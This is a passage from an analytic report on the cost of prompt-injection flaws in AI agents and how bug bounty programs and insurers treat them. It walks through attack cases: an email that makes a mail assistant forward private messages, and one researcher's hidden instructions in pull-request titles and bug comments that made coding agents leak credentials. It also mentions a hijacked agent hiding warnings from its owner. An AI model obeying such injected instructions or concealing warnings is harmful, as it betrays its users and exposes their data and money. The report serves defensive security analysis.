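Victims sometimes get money back, which would lower the mean loss. The FBI's recovery team asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers, and in 2025 it froze $679 million of $1.16 billion in attempted thefts, or 58%. Taking 58% off every loss would overstate recoveries, because the team handled only 3,900 incidents out of about a million complaints, and the money it froze equals about 3% of the losses reported that year. Frozen money also hasn't yet been returned to its owner.

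According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, the team forwards the details of a transfer to the receiving bank if the case meets its criteria. This could help a customer who paid a false invoice and noticed quickly. A hijacked agent could delay discovery by hiding warning messages from the owner. The 58% figure does not cover gift cards bought with a stored card, where any refund would depend on the card issuer and the shop.

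The $250,000 for the developer's response is more than a typical incident costs. Verizon found a median of about $25,000 for incident response, although the most expensive cases cost around $480,000. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) reports an average of $152,000 for crisis services, such as investigators and lawyers, at companies with less than $2 billion in revenue. An attack on 4,000 mailboxes would affect more people than most incidents at small companies, and the developer would have to work out which messages left each mailbox. Logs that can't distinguish the attacker's forwarding from the user's would make that slow.

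### Losses from attacks on agents

Insurers have little claims history for pricing AI-driven losses, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes incident data as scarce but growing quickly, and suggests using the costs of similar incidents that didn't involve AI. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) does this with records of data breaches and software outages, but doesn't treat them as direct evidence of how often agents will cause claims.

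The FBI's report labels 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, as related to AI. This total doesn't measure losses from hijacked agents, because the report discusses it under AI used in cybercrime, which includes criminals who use AI to deceive people. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes a coding agent that accidentally deleted production databases at the company PocketOS in April 2026. The incident shows how much damage an agent's permissions allow, but not how often attackers would cause such damage.

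Even good loss records would quickly go out of date. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that tables of past losses become less useful as the technology changes, and that an industry-wide average hides large differences between systems. It proposes using attack tests to supply some of the missing information. An agent that withstands sustained attempts to make it leak data or move money is much less likely to cause the largest losses.

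### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if rare, very large values contribute much of its mean. In Cyentia's data, the median loss is $603,000, less than a twentieth of the $14 million mean, and the 95th percentile is $32 million. A lognormal distribution with the same median and 95th percentile would have a mean of about $11 million, which is consistent with the warning in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* that this distribution understates extreme losses.

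Averages from small samples are unreliable when the distribution of losses has a heavy tail. Suppose again that 1% of the mail assistant's victims lose $50,000 and the rest lose $100. Someone who interviewed 100 victims would have a 37% chance of finding nobody with a large loss, and in that case would estimate the mean loss at $100 instead of about $600.

The Pareto distribution is a standard model of such losses. For a smallest loss m and a tail index α, the chance of a loss above x is (m ÷ x)^α. A lower α means a heavier tail, and the mean is:

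α × m ÷ (α − 1), if α is greater than 1

With m = $200, the mean is $600 at α = 1.5, $1,200 at α = 1.2 and $2,200 at α = 1.1. When α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite, so the sample average does not converge as the sample grows.

Researchers disagree about whether cyber losses have a finite mean. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and concluded that most types have an infinite mean, which would make them very hard to insure. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, studied complaints to the French Gendarmerie and found a heavy tail with a finite mean. Part of the difference may come from the records, since people report small losses to the police that would never appear in a collection of major incidents.

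The number of users and the money the attacker can reach through them set a maximum on the losses from one flaw in the mail assistant. The expected loss is therefore finite, but it may depend heavily on that maximum. A spending limit enforced by the card issuer can reduce the expected loss even if hardly any purchases would have reached it.

### One flaw, many victims at once

FAIR's average of 120 loss events could arise in two very different situations. In one, each of the 200,000 users has an independent 0.06% chance of losing $600, as with unrelated card thefts. The number of victims would nearly always fall between 90 and 150, and the total loss would stay close to $72,000, which the developer could budget for.

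A flaw in a shared agent has a 95% chance of harming no one and a 5% chance of harming 2,400 people, who would lose $1.44 million in total. The average loss is still $72,000, but the victims' losses all depend on the same email, the same software and the same delay in fixing the flaw. *R-BED* explains that this kind of dependence affects everything about the total loss except its mean.

*R-BED* therefore recommends also calculating a stressed loss, the loss in a severe but plausible scenario with its assumptions listed. This doesn't require a probability, because the purpose is to find out whether the organization could survive the loss. If an attacker emailed all 200,000 users of the mail assistant, the formula would give 120,000 victims and a loss of $72.25 million, even with response costs held at $250,000, and a small developer might not survive claims for a tenth of that.

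The true figure might be lower, because losses rarely grow in proportion to the number of people affected. Cyentia found in earlier studies that breaches don't cost a fixed amount per record. An attacker with access to 120,000 mailboxes would also struggle to write convincing invoices for all of them, unless another AI system wrote them. The formula is more reliable near 4,000 users than at either extreme.

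The same dependence extends beyond a single product. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* warns that shared models and agent software could turn one failure into thousands of insurance claims from otherwise unrelated companies. Software supply chain incidents, which are similar, make up only 2% of Verizon's claims, but the most expensive 2.5% of these incidents exceeded $100 million. Even those amounts reflect policy limits rather than full losses.

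### Who bears the loss

The $84,500 is a loss to society as a whole. If the developer compensated nobody, its own share would be 5% of the response costs, or $12,500, and users and the people they deal with would bear the other $72,000.

| Loss | Who bears it at first | Who may end up paying |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases with the stored card | User or card issuer | The shop, if the issuer reverses the charge |
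| A false invoice paid by a contact | The contact | The contact's insurer; the user or developer, after a claim |
| Goods ordered through a stolen shop account | User or shop | Card issuer or shop |
| Exposed private messages | The user and everyone who wrote to her | The developer, after a claim or a fine |
| Investigation and notices to users | Developer | The developer's insurer |

Refund rules often depend on whether the account holder authorized the payment. A user whose assistant bought gift cards for a stranger would say she never approved the purchase. The issuer could reply that she stored the card and let the assistant use it. A customer who pays a false invoice is in a weaker position with the bank, because the customer did order the transfer.

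Whether the developer has to pay depends on its contracts and on whether it was careless. Receiving the report of the flaw probably increases its liability. Before then, it could argue that it didn't know about this particular attack, but a user robbed three months later could use the report's date to show that it did.

### What insurers cover

Cyber insurance typically pays for investigation, data recovery, lost business and legal costs after a security event. The difficulty with agents is deciding whether such an event has occurred. Claims Journal quotes Karthik Ramakrishnan, whose company Armilla AI sells AI insurance, as saying that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorized use of credentials. The mail assistant's flaw does involve an attacker, but the assistant uses a valid token that the user granted it, so a policy that pays only for "unauthorized access"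 could lead to a dispute.

Most insurers are clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI instead of excluding it, according to Claims Journal. QBE, for instance, says its policies still apply when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Some executives are discussing exclusions for failures of a shared model or platform that affect many companies at once, and for costly decisions by an agent that was working as designed. The first exclusion could apply to a flaw in a popular agent. The second shouldn't apply to a hijacked agent, although an insurer might argue that an agent following an attacker's instructions is working as designed.

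General liability insurance, which covers injury and damage to others, is changing faster. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three standard clauses that insurers can add to exclude harm from generative AI. The exclusions apply to bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which can include some privacy claims. If users' messages leak, the developer's general liability policy may no longer apply.

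This difference between types of policy explains some of the conflicting accounts. Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the problem, because her company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk. A month later, the law firm Stewarts looked at cyber policies in particular and found, in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), that exclusions which would leave the victim of an AI attack without cover are not yet widespread.

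Stewarts is less optimistic about coverage for the company that operates the agent. That company's cyber policy doesn't automatically cover harm to third parties, and its professional liability policy generally requires someone to allege a wrongful act. Stewarts was considering agents that attack other companies on their own, but the developer of a hijacked mail assistant could face the same gap in coverage.

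Conditions may also depend on how much freedom the agent has. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* reports that insurers are starting to distinguish between AI under real human supervision and AI that acts with little or none. The mail assistant sends messages without approval, so its developer could face higher premiums or narrower cover. Adding an approval step could therefore save money on insurance as well as prevent some attacks.

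Insurance will do little for most of the 2,400 victims. Cyber policies mainly protect companies, and a $100 loss would be far below the deductible (the part of a loss the policyholder pays) on nearly all of them. A contact's company that lost $50,000 to a false invoice might recover it if its policy covers payments its own staff approved.

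## What existing reward programs accept, pay and publish

The mail assistant's developer can estimate the expected loss from the forwarding flaw at $84,500, but the large reward programs don't require such an estimate. They set payments by the kind of harm a researcher demonstrates, the product affected and, in some programs, the quality of the report. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic pay for flaws in their own products, while 0DIN pays for flaws in other companies' products.

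### Which harms qualify

Google announced its AI Vulnerability Reward Program on 6 October 2025. The program puts abuse and security flaws in AI products under one set of rules (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we’re securing the AI frontier*), which define harms by their effect on a victim. The top category, "rogue actions", covers attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear effect on security. The next covers leaks of sensitive data without the user's approval. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* also lists theft of a model's parameters, lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, and some kinds of phishing through Google's own sites.

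Press accounts seem to conflict on whether Google's program covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that Google excludes it, along with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it is supposed to refuse. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists prompt injection among the covered flaws. Both can be right if Google pays for an injection that leaks a message or deletes an appointment, but not for one that only changes what the model writes. The definition in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* fits this reading, since it covers any flaw in which interaction with a model is integral.

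OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026. The program accepts reports of attacks in which third-party text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it act harmfully or leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. It also accepts reports of OpenAI's agents doing something forbidden on OpenAI's own website at scale, and of any other harmful agent action if the report shows plausible and material harm. According to SecurityWeek, the products covered include the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex and connectors.

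Microsoft first checks a flaw's severity, then looks up its type in a payment table. Its standing Copilot program accepts flaws rated Critical, Important or Moderate.

Anthropic's rules contain the least about agents. Its policy of 7 May 2026 covers flaws in "infrastructure and code" and has no category for a hijacked agent, although it discusses attacks that get past the permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code. On the same day, Anthropic closed its older disclosure program and sent researchers to the bounty (Anthropic, 2026).

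0DIN accepts the widest range of submissions. Its *AI Bug Bounty* offers $500 for a prompt that only gets past a model's refusal, and more for abuse of an agent's tools or for a chain of injections with real-world consequences.

### What the forwarding flaw would earn

Suppose each of the four companies had built the mail assistant, and the researcher could also submit the flaw to 0DIN. The table shows each program's closest category and the highest base amount listed for it.

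| Program | Rules dated | Closest category | Highest base amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AI program | October 2025 | Sensitive data theft, flagship product | $15,000 |
| Microsoft, standing Copilot program | April 2026 | Information disclosure, Critical | $12,000 |
| Microsoft, 365 Copilot event | February to March 2026 | Inference manipulation or information disclosure, Critical | $8,000 |
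| OpenAI, safety program | March 2026 | Third-party prompt injection | $7,500, a press figure |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | None specific to agents | Policy gives no general amounts |
| 0DIN | December 2026 | High: abuse of tools | $5,000 |

How much Google pays depends on the product. Gmail and Calendar are flagship products, so a mail agent would be in the best-paid tier. Google pays up to $20,000 for rogue actions in that tier and up to $15,000 in the standard tier, which includes AI Studio and the coding agent Jules. For data theft, it pays up to $15,000 in both tiers and up to $10,000 in its other products. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists a maximum of $5,000 for phishing and model theft. Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise the top reward to $30,000.

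Google pays more for attacks that change an account than for attacks that steal data from it. For calendars, Nassi and colleagues ranked theft above changes. Google requires a change to have a clear effect on security, which may exclude the most trivial deletions. Even so, a researcher who has shown only that messages can be stolen has good reason to test whether the calendar can be changed too.

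Payments are often well below the maximum. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says an invitation-only AI hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or about $5,700 per report. By October, Google's total for AI flaws was just over $430,000, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn. If that total includes the event, researchers earned very little from AI flaws outside it. Google paid over $17 million across all its programs in 2025.

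OpenAI's announcement gives no reward amounts. SecurityWeek reports that researchers can earn up to $7,500 for a severe, "consistently reproducible" flaw with clear recommendations for fixing it, and that OpenAI decides the amounts at its discretion. An attack that works 60% of the time meets the 50% condition, but OpenAI might not consider it consistently reproducible.

OpenAI's separate Security Bug Bounty pays far more than this program. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that, after an increase in November, critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and Codex earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and exceptional ones up to $100,000. OpenAI's triagers can move a report between the two programs. If they treated the forwarding flaw as a security vulnerability instead of a safety issue, the researcher could earn at least four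 times as much.

The forwarding email could similarly fit two of 0DIN's levels. Tool abuse is in the $5,000 level, but the $15,000 level includes anything an attacker could use against a live deployment today, which arguably includes the email.

### Microsoft's two Copilot tables

From 17 February to 18 March 2026, Microsoft ran a bounty on Microsoft 365 Copilot for researchers taking part in its Zero Day Quest hacking event. For each type of flaw, the payment table lists separate amounts for high-, medium- and low-quality reports. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, the standing program for the consumer version of Copilot, uses the same layout, but a few amounts differ. Each range in the table below runs from the payment for a low-quality report to the payment for a high-quality one.

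| Type of flaw | Event, Critical | Standing program, Critical | Standing program, Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $10,000–$30,000 | $10,000–$30,000 | $1,000–$5,000 |
| Server-side request forgery | $10,000–$20,000 | $10,000–$20,000 | $500–$3,000 |
| Information disclosure | $2,000–$8,000 | $4,000–$12,000 | $500–$2,000 |
| Inference manipulation | $2,000–$8,000 | $2,000–$8,000 | $250–$1,000 |

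Microsoft's reward table lists prompt injection under inference manipulation. A zero-click injection that steals another user's data is rated Critical, but even the best report of one earns $8,000. A poor report of a Critical code injection, which makes Microsoft's systems run an attacker's program, earns $10,000. The severity levels evidently rank flaws only within a row of the table.

Microsoft doesn't explain the gap. It may be because code running on a shared server could harm many customers at once, whereas an email with injected instructions usually exposes one mailbox at a time. But an attacker can send that email to any number of people.

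Microsoft pays the single highest award for which a report qualifies, so a researcher may earn more than the amount in the lowest row. In the standing program, a theft of messages could count as information disclosure and earn $12,000 instead of $8,000. The Copilot flaw EchoLeak let an attacker extract data through a Teams service. This resembles server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a company's server to send requests on their behalf, so a report documenting this step might qualify for $20,000.

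Under the same rule, Microsoft doesn't add awards together. Someone who shows that an email can make an agent steal messages, edit the calendar and spend money receives only the highest of the three awards, so researchers have little reason to keep testing after the first success unless another effect would earn more. Anthropic pays one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause, which probably has the same result for agents, since a single injection causes all the effects.

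The 2026 event also paid nothing for Moderate flaws. Microsoft advertised rewards from $250, but the lowest payment in the event's table was $1,250. At its 2025 event, Microsoft doubled awards both for prompt injections that stole a user's data without interaction and for code injection into Copilot, which widened the dollar gap between the two. The 2026 rules list no such bonus.

Report quality can affect the payment more than severity does. Both programs pay $4,000 for an excellent report of an Important prompt injection and $2,000 for a poor report of a Critical one.

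### What a report has to prove

All five programs require evidence that someone else can check. Microsoft asks for the ID of the Copilot conversation so its engineers can look up what happened. The flaw must also work on the latest version. Google asks researchers to verify their reports themselves and explain the threat in plain language. 0DIN's own researchers review each submission, and an attack that works on models from several companies can move up from the lowest level.

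Anthropic requires a working proof of concept, which is an example that triggers the flaw. But it forbids researchers from exploiting a flaw further than they must to prove it exists, or from using data they come across. For example, a researcher who found a password reset link in a stranger's forwarded mail couldn't follow it to see what it opened.

Only OpenAI sets a numerical success rate, but it doesn't specify in its announcement how many trials a researcher must run. It also requires anyone testing connectors to obey the terms of the outside services involved. A researcher with OpenAI's permission to attack an agent might therefore still break a mail provider's rules by sending the agent malicious messages.

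Reward programs now require stronger evidence because people use AI to write large numbers of reports. Anthropic closes theoretical reports from AI tools or automated scanners without payment. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July 2026 (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its program for open-source software, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google said that most of the automated submissions were invalid and promised an update in early 2027. In the meantime, it is sending researchers to its other programs. Google's AI program is separate, but programs for agents could easily face the same problem. False reports about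 agents take more work to reject because one failed test isn't enough to rule out a flaw.

### Why some reports earn nothing

Google and OpenAI have given several reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Google says a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Kotsovinos and Flynn add that the in-product feedback button records the model version and context, which Google's safety teams need to retrain the model. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in 2023, it argued that safety problems in a model are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*).

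The argument about fixing is weak, because OpenAI now pays for prompt injection, which nobody can fully fix either. OpenAI also pays for some jailbreaks. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward in a private program from $25,000 to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set of biological safety questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also seeks universal jailbreaks, outside the main bounty. Companies can evidently judge jailbreak reports when they define the test in advance.

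The point about the user's own session is stronger. A user who persuades a chatbot to be rude harms nobody, and a program that paid for every such conversation would be overwhelmed with reports. With an agent, however, the same trick can do harm if an attacker puts it in an email that someone else's agent reads. A researcher who finds such a trick should therefore report that it lets an attacker hijack the agent, rather than report it as a jailbreak.

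Microsoft applies the same reasoning to prompt injection and doesn't pay for attacks that affect only the attacker. This rule can exclude valid reports, because researchers have to test on their own accounts. If a researcher emails an attack to herself and her assistant forwards her messages, she has no evidence of a victim other than herself. She can avoid the problem by using two accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim. Microsoft encouraged this in its rules for the 2025 event.

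The Microsoft 365 Copilot event excluded flaws in agents that users had built insecurely. Similarly, if a user turns on a mode that lets Claude Code edit files without asking, and other software on the machine then runs one of those files, Anthropic holds the user responsible. A company can't repair every careless design its customers create, and paying for flaws in those designs would reward researchers who build a weak agent to break it.

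But customers can build only with the tools the company supplies. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* cites research by the security company Zenity Labs, which found that most tools for building agents lack adequate safeguards, including those from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The customer who built the agent may have no reward program, leaving researchers nowhere to submit the report. A fairer rule would require the company that supplies the tools to accept the report if the attack also works on an agent built with the recommended settings.

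Companies also refuse to pay for weaknesses they are already working on. Microsoft excludes whole categories of flaw while it investigates "broad mitigations". Anthropic warns that it will probably close reports about bypassing Claude Code's permission prompts as duplicates if a planned fix covers them. These rules avoid paying many people for the same problem, but researchers who report prompt injection could go unpaid for years while companies work on a fix.

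### Rules across the industry

Most developers of AI products have less detailed rules than these five programs, and many have none. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. Of these, 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw, 40% offered rewards, and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Companies that make models did best, with only 8% lacking a channel.

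The researchers then counted how often policies accepted or excluded each type of AI flaw.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues report that 10 of the 14 policies that mention prompt injection (71%) accept reports of it. The other 250 companies either have no policy or don't mention prompt injection in it. A researcher who finds a hijackable agent at one of these companies will probably have to ask whether the company would accept the report and pay for it.

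How a researcher describes a flaw may therefore affect whether a company accepts it. Every policy that mentions unauthorized access to data accepts reports of such access, so it is safer to report the mail assistant's flaw as a theft of private messages than as a prompt injection, though both descriptions are true.

Thirty-three programs published enough information to compare what they pay. Twenty used the same amounts for AI flaws and ordinary ones, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for its most serious ordinary flaws. Microsoft's $8,000 and $30,000 fit this pattern.

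The most common reason for exclusion was a lack of demonstrable impact, followed by the view that the model was behaving as expected. Some companies also objected that a result couldn't be reproduced consistently. Piao and colleagues cite critics who accuse AI companies of relying on "security through obscurity" and of giving researchers too little legal protection. They also compared the policies with a database of AI incidents and found that most incidents concerned harmful content, which programs often exclude. The database also collects discrimination, misinformation and environmental harm, most of which a bug bounty couldn't address, so the comparison doesn't show that companies are ignoring the most common security flaws.

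The study's data end in August 2025, before Google's AI program and OpenAI's safety program began. Those programs have made the rules for agents clearer at two of the largest companies, but they aren't evidence of any change at the 96 companies that had no way to receive a report.

### Rewards without public notice

Even when a company pays for a report, its users may never hear about the flaw. In the best-known case, the researcher Aonan Guan attacked three coding agents that work with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on code stored at GitHub. According to The Next Web, he hid instructions in text the agents read as part of their work.

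| Agent | Where the instructions were | What the attack did | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a proposed code change | Posted stolen credentials in a comment | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | A fake "trusted" section in a bug report | Published the agent's own access key | Undisclosed |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | A comment in a bug report, hidden from human readers | Made the agent follow the instructions once a developer gave it the task | $500 |

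None of the three companies assigned a CVE or published an advisory, a notice that tells users about a flaw and the versions it affects.

Guan reported the first flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens, and he confirmed that it could. In November, Anthropic raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4, paid him $100 and added a warning to its documentation. The payment looks very low for that rating, but it equals the amount that Anthropic's May 2026 policy offers for reports that lead to a change in the documentation. The same policy gives flaws in GitHub Actions a lower status unless they affect Anthropic's core products. It is unclear whether either rule applied in November, since this version of the policy came later.

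Under such a rule, the reward depends on which remedy the company chooses. If Anthropic had changed the software in response to the same report, the $100 rule would not have applied. A company that pays less for flaws it only documents therefore saves money on rewards when it documents a flaw instead of fixing it.

GitHub first called the Copilot flaw a "known issue" that it couldn't reproduce, then paid $500 for it in March 2026. GitHub's *Rewards Structure* lists $4,000 to $10,000 for medium-severity flaws, including those that expose titles from private bug reports. GitHub must therefore have judged the agent's hijacking to be below medium severity, or paid for it outside the usual scale.

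The Next Web attributes the companies' silence to the lack of an established way to disclose flaws in agents. The usual fixes for prompt injection are only partial, so a company can't announce that a new version is safe. This explains some of the hesitation, but other companies have disclosed such flaws. SearchLeak and the AgenticMail flaw each have a CVE, and Anthropic's own connector for the version-control system Git has three.

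In its written policy, OpenAI (2025) commits to assigning CVEs to security issues that outsiders report in its products, but only if they are technical vulnerabilities. Its safety program accepts problems that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, so someone who reports a hijacked agent there could earn a reward without the problem getting a CVE.

People who run an older version are the most affected. Many teams keep an automated tool on one version so that an update can't break their work, and they rely on scanning software to warn them if that version is found to be unsafe. Without a CVE, the scanner doesn't report the flaw, and the team has no reason to replace access keys that an attacker may have copied before the update. The Next Web suggests that attackers are already exploiting flaws of this kind, but it names no victims of these three attacks.

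Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them not to reveal a flaw until it gives written confirmation. In this case, users learned about the problem because Guan published it. 0DIN pays researchers before publication and turns their findings into tests and other security products it sells. A company that buys these products could learn of a flaw before ordinary users do.

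The mail assistant runs on its developer's servers, so one update would protect all 200,000 users without any action from them. But the update can't retrieve messages the assistant has already forwarded. If the developer finds signs that someone used the flaw, it should tell the affected users which messages left their mailboxes and when, so they can change any passwords those messages contained and warn the people they write to about false invoices.

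## Valuing a flaw whose reach is uncertain

Nobody has tested whether the email that makes the mail assistant forward private messages can also make it spend money, leave instructions in its notes or spread the attack to other users. Those effects could do far more harm than the theft of the messages, and the developer has to decide what to do about the flaw before anyone knows whether they are possible.

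### Where the uncertainty comes from

| What nobody knows yet | In the mail assistant | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| What users have granted | How many users stored a card or connected a work mailbox | The developer, from its own records |
| What lies beyond the account | Which shops, banks and employers would accept a stolen reset link | Each outside company, for its own service |
| How the model will change | Whether next month's version follows the email more often or less | The developer, by retesting |
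| What the researcher wasn't allowed to test | Other people's accounts and outside services | The developer, on accounts it creates for the purpose |

User permissions are the easiest to establish, because the developer can count stored cards in an afternoon without reading anyone's mail. The count can greatly change how much a report is worth. Meta considers the number of vulnerable users when it sets a reward. For flaws in other companies' apps that connect to Facebook, it generally pays only if the flaw may affect more than 200,000 Facebook users.

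A flaw is harder to value when the agent connects to other systems. GitHub gives a low value to an otherwise critical flaw if an attacker would have to combine it with another flaw that doesn't currently exist. That is reasonable for a company that can inspect all the parts, but the mail assistant's developer can't inspect every shop where its users have accounts.

The missing part of an attack may also be found later. Meta's *Looking Back at Our Bug Bounty Program in 2022* (2022) describes a flaw in account recovery that let an attacker take over accounts that did not use two-factor authentication, a second login check. While Meta was investigating, the same researcher found a way to combine an earlier discovery with a separate flaw in the second check.

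A model update can make a valid finding impossible to reproduce. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, recommends that a program's rules state which model versions count. The developer should also keep the version the researcher attacked available for testing, because the researcher could otherwise lose an already earned reward after a routine update.

The limits on testing come partly from the law and partly from the programs' own rules. Google allows researchers to target only their own accounts. Meta asks researchers to use test accounts. For outside apps, it lets them only watch the data passing between the app and their own device, unless the app's owner has authorized more. GitLab (2026), which runs a platform for software development, strongly recommends testing on a local copy, but this isn't possible for the mail assistant because it runs only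 on its developer's servers.

A researcher could probably send herself a reset link from her own shop account, but she would need a bank's permission to test its fraud checks with a false payment. An honest report will therefore often show less than an attacker could do, and the lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that an effect is impossible.

### Should a program pay for effects nobody has shown?

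If a program pays only for demonstrated effects, triagers can check whether a report qualifies. Under its general rules as of February 2025, Google judges a report's quality by the impact it demonstrates and disregards potential impact. Eddings likewise asks for concrete consequences, such as data leaving the system, and requires every attack on an agent to involve private data.

Such a rule matters more now that a language model can write pages about what a flaw might lead to. Google says in *Expanding Transparency* that the average report has tripled in length and that it receives 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023. It has tightened some of its rules in response. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that a memory flaw in Chrome now earns a base reward of $500, and more if attackers can reach and exploit it. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports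 that the company wants "concrete proof" for flaws in parts of the Linux kernel it doesn't maintain.

Like a high minimum success rate, this rule gives researchers a reason to delay a report, for instance while they try to make the mail assistant buy something. If two people find the same flaw, the one who ignores the limits on testing can demonstrate more effects and earns more. The rule also undervalues effects that are too dangerous to test.

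Some companies pay for the most damage a flaw could do, so a researcher can stop early and let the company work out the rest. Meta pays for the "maximum security impact found internally", and it based its 2022 award for an account-recovery flaw, $163,000 including bonuses, on the maximum potential impact. Google's panel also considers the maximum impact, and it routinely pays more for good reports where the researcher missed part of a flaw's effect or couldn't fully analyze it. Google also insists on demonstrated impact, which is compatible with this approach if the researcher has to prove that an attack works and the panel then decides how far it could go.

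"Maximum impact" is a hard standard to apply to a mail agent, because almost any mailbox might contain a password to something valuable. A program that paid for every plausible effect would be paying for speculation. The company also has a conflict of interest, since each further effect its engineers confirm raises the reward it owes, and the researcher can't see how thoroughly they looked.

Charging for reports would discourage speculative ones. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) describes how the cryptocurrency project Firedancer makes researchers destroy one SOL, a unit of cryptocurrency, for each report they want considered for a reward. But a fee also discourages people who have found a real flaw and don't know how far it reaches.

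### How language models score speculative reports

Companies have started using AI for the first review of security reports. Ng reports that HackenProof, a reward platform for cryptocurrency companies, uses it to triage 70% of submissions without human involvement. HackerOne, which runs programs for many companies, uses AI agents to close only clear-cut cases, such as spam and duplicates. If a model classifies speculation as fact, it will rank a speculative report above a serious one.

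*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, October 2026) tested eight language models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. The vendor and the researcher had already agreed on a CVSS rating for each report. The models scored the reports in 30 setups, using several kinds of prompt.

The best prompted setups assigned the correct severity level to 49.58% of the 240 reports. Answering "medium" every time would have been right for 39.17%. Retraining smaller models on other reports raised the best result to 56.25%, but that figure is probably too high because the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports.

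In every setup, the model scored at least 45.4% of the reports too high, and in the worst setup it scored 91.0% too high. The lower figure alone is weak evidence of bias. Any score above the agreed one counts as an overestimate, even by a tenth of a point, so an unbiased model would overestimate nearly half the time. The results for minor flaws are stronger evidence. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognized as low more than one of the 25 reports that vendors and researchers had rated low.

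Feng and colleagues say this happens because a single plausible route to serious harm is enough for a high score, but a low score requires that no such route exists, which reports rarely establish. They then examined four reports closely and found three recurring errors.

The models scored possible effects as actual ones. One report described a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite files, which could allow the attacker to plant login keys. The agreed rating was no loss of confidentiality, but every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss as high. Similarly, if the mail assistant's report mentioned that a thief could get into the user's bank account, a model might score the flaw as if the thief had already done so.

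The models also treated any attack with a large effect as crossing an authorization boundary, which means reaching something outside the flawed program's authority. The CVSS 3.0 specification gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that compromises all of a computer's system files. This flaw crosses no boundary, because Word and the files fall under the same authority, but all eight models answered that it did. Similarly, if a user lets the mail assistant read her whole mailbox, the theft of every message in it is very harmful but crosses no boundary.

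When a report left out a fact, the models scored the flaw as if the worst case were true. The mail assistant's report doesn't establish whether the assistant saves text from incoming mail in its notes. CVSS treats this as unknown, but a model would probably score the flaw as if the assistant saves the text.

These results come from older models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Because of cost, Feng and colleagues tested the newest models on only four reports. In that test, Claude Opus 5.5 did all the arithmetic correctly but went beyond the evidence. One report described a service that let people change an account's email address without entering the password. Opus 5.5 inferred that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored the flaw 6.1. The score fell to 4.2 after a model rewrote the report to separate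 claims from observed effects.

But it isn't clear that 6.1 was too high. Anyone who controls an account's email address can usually reset its password, so Opus 5.5's argument had some merit. Huntr published a score of 8.1 for this flaw, which assumes the takeover, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 3.5. These two sources disagree on three of the four reports. The 49.58% therefore reflects disagreement among people as well as errors by models, and nobody has measured how much comes from each.

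### Scoring the attacker's capability

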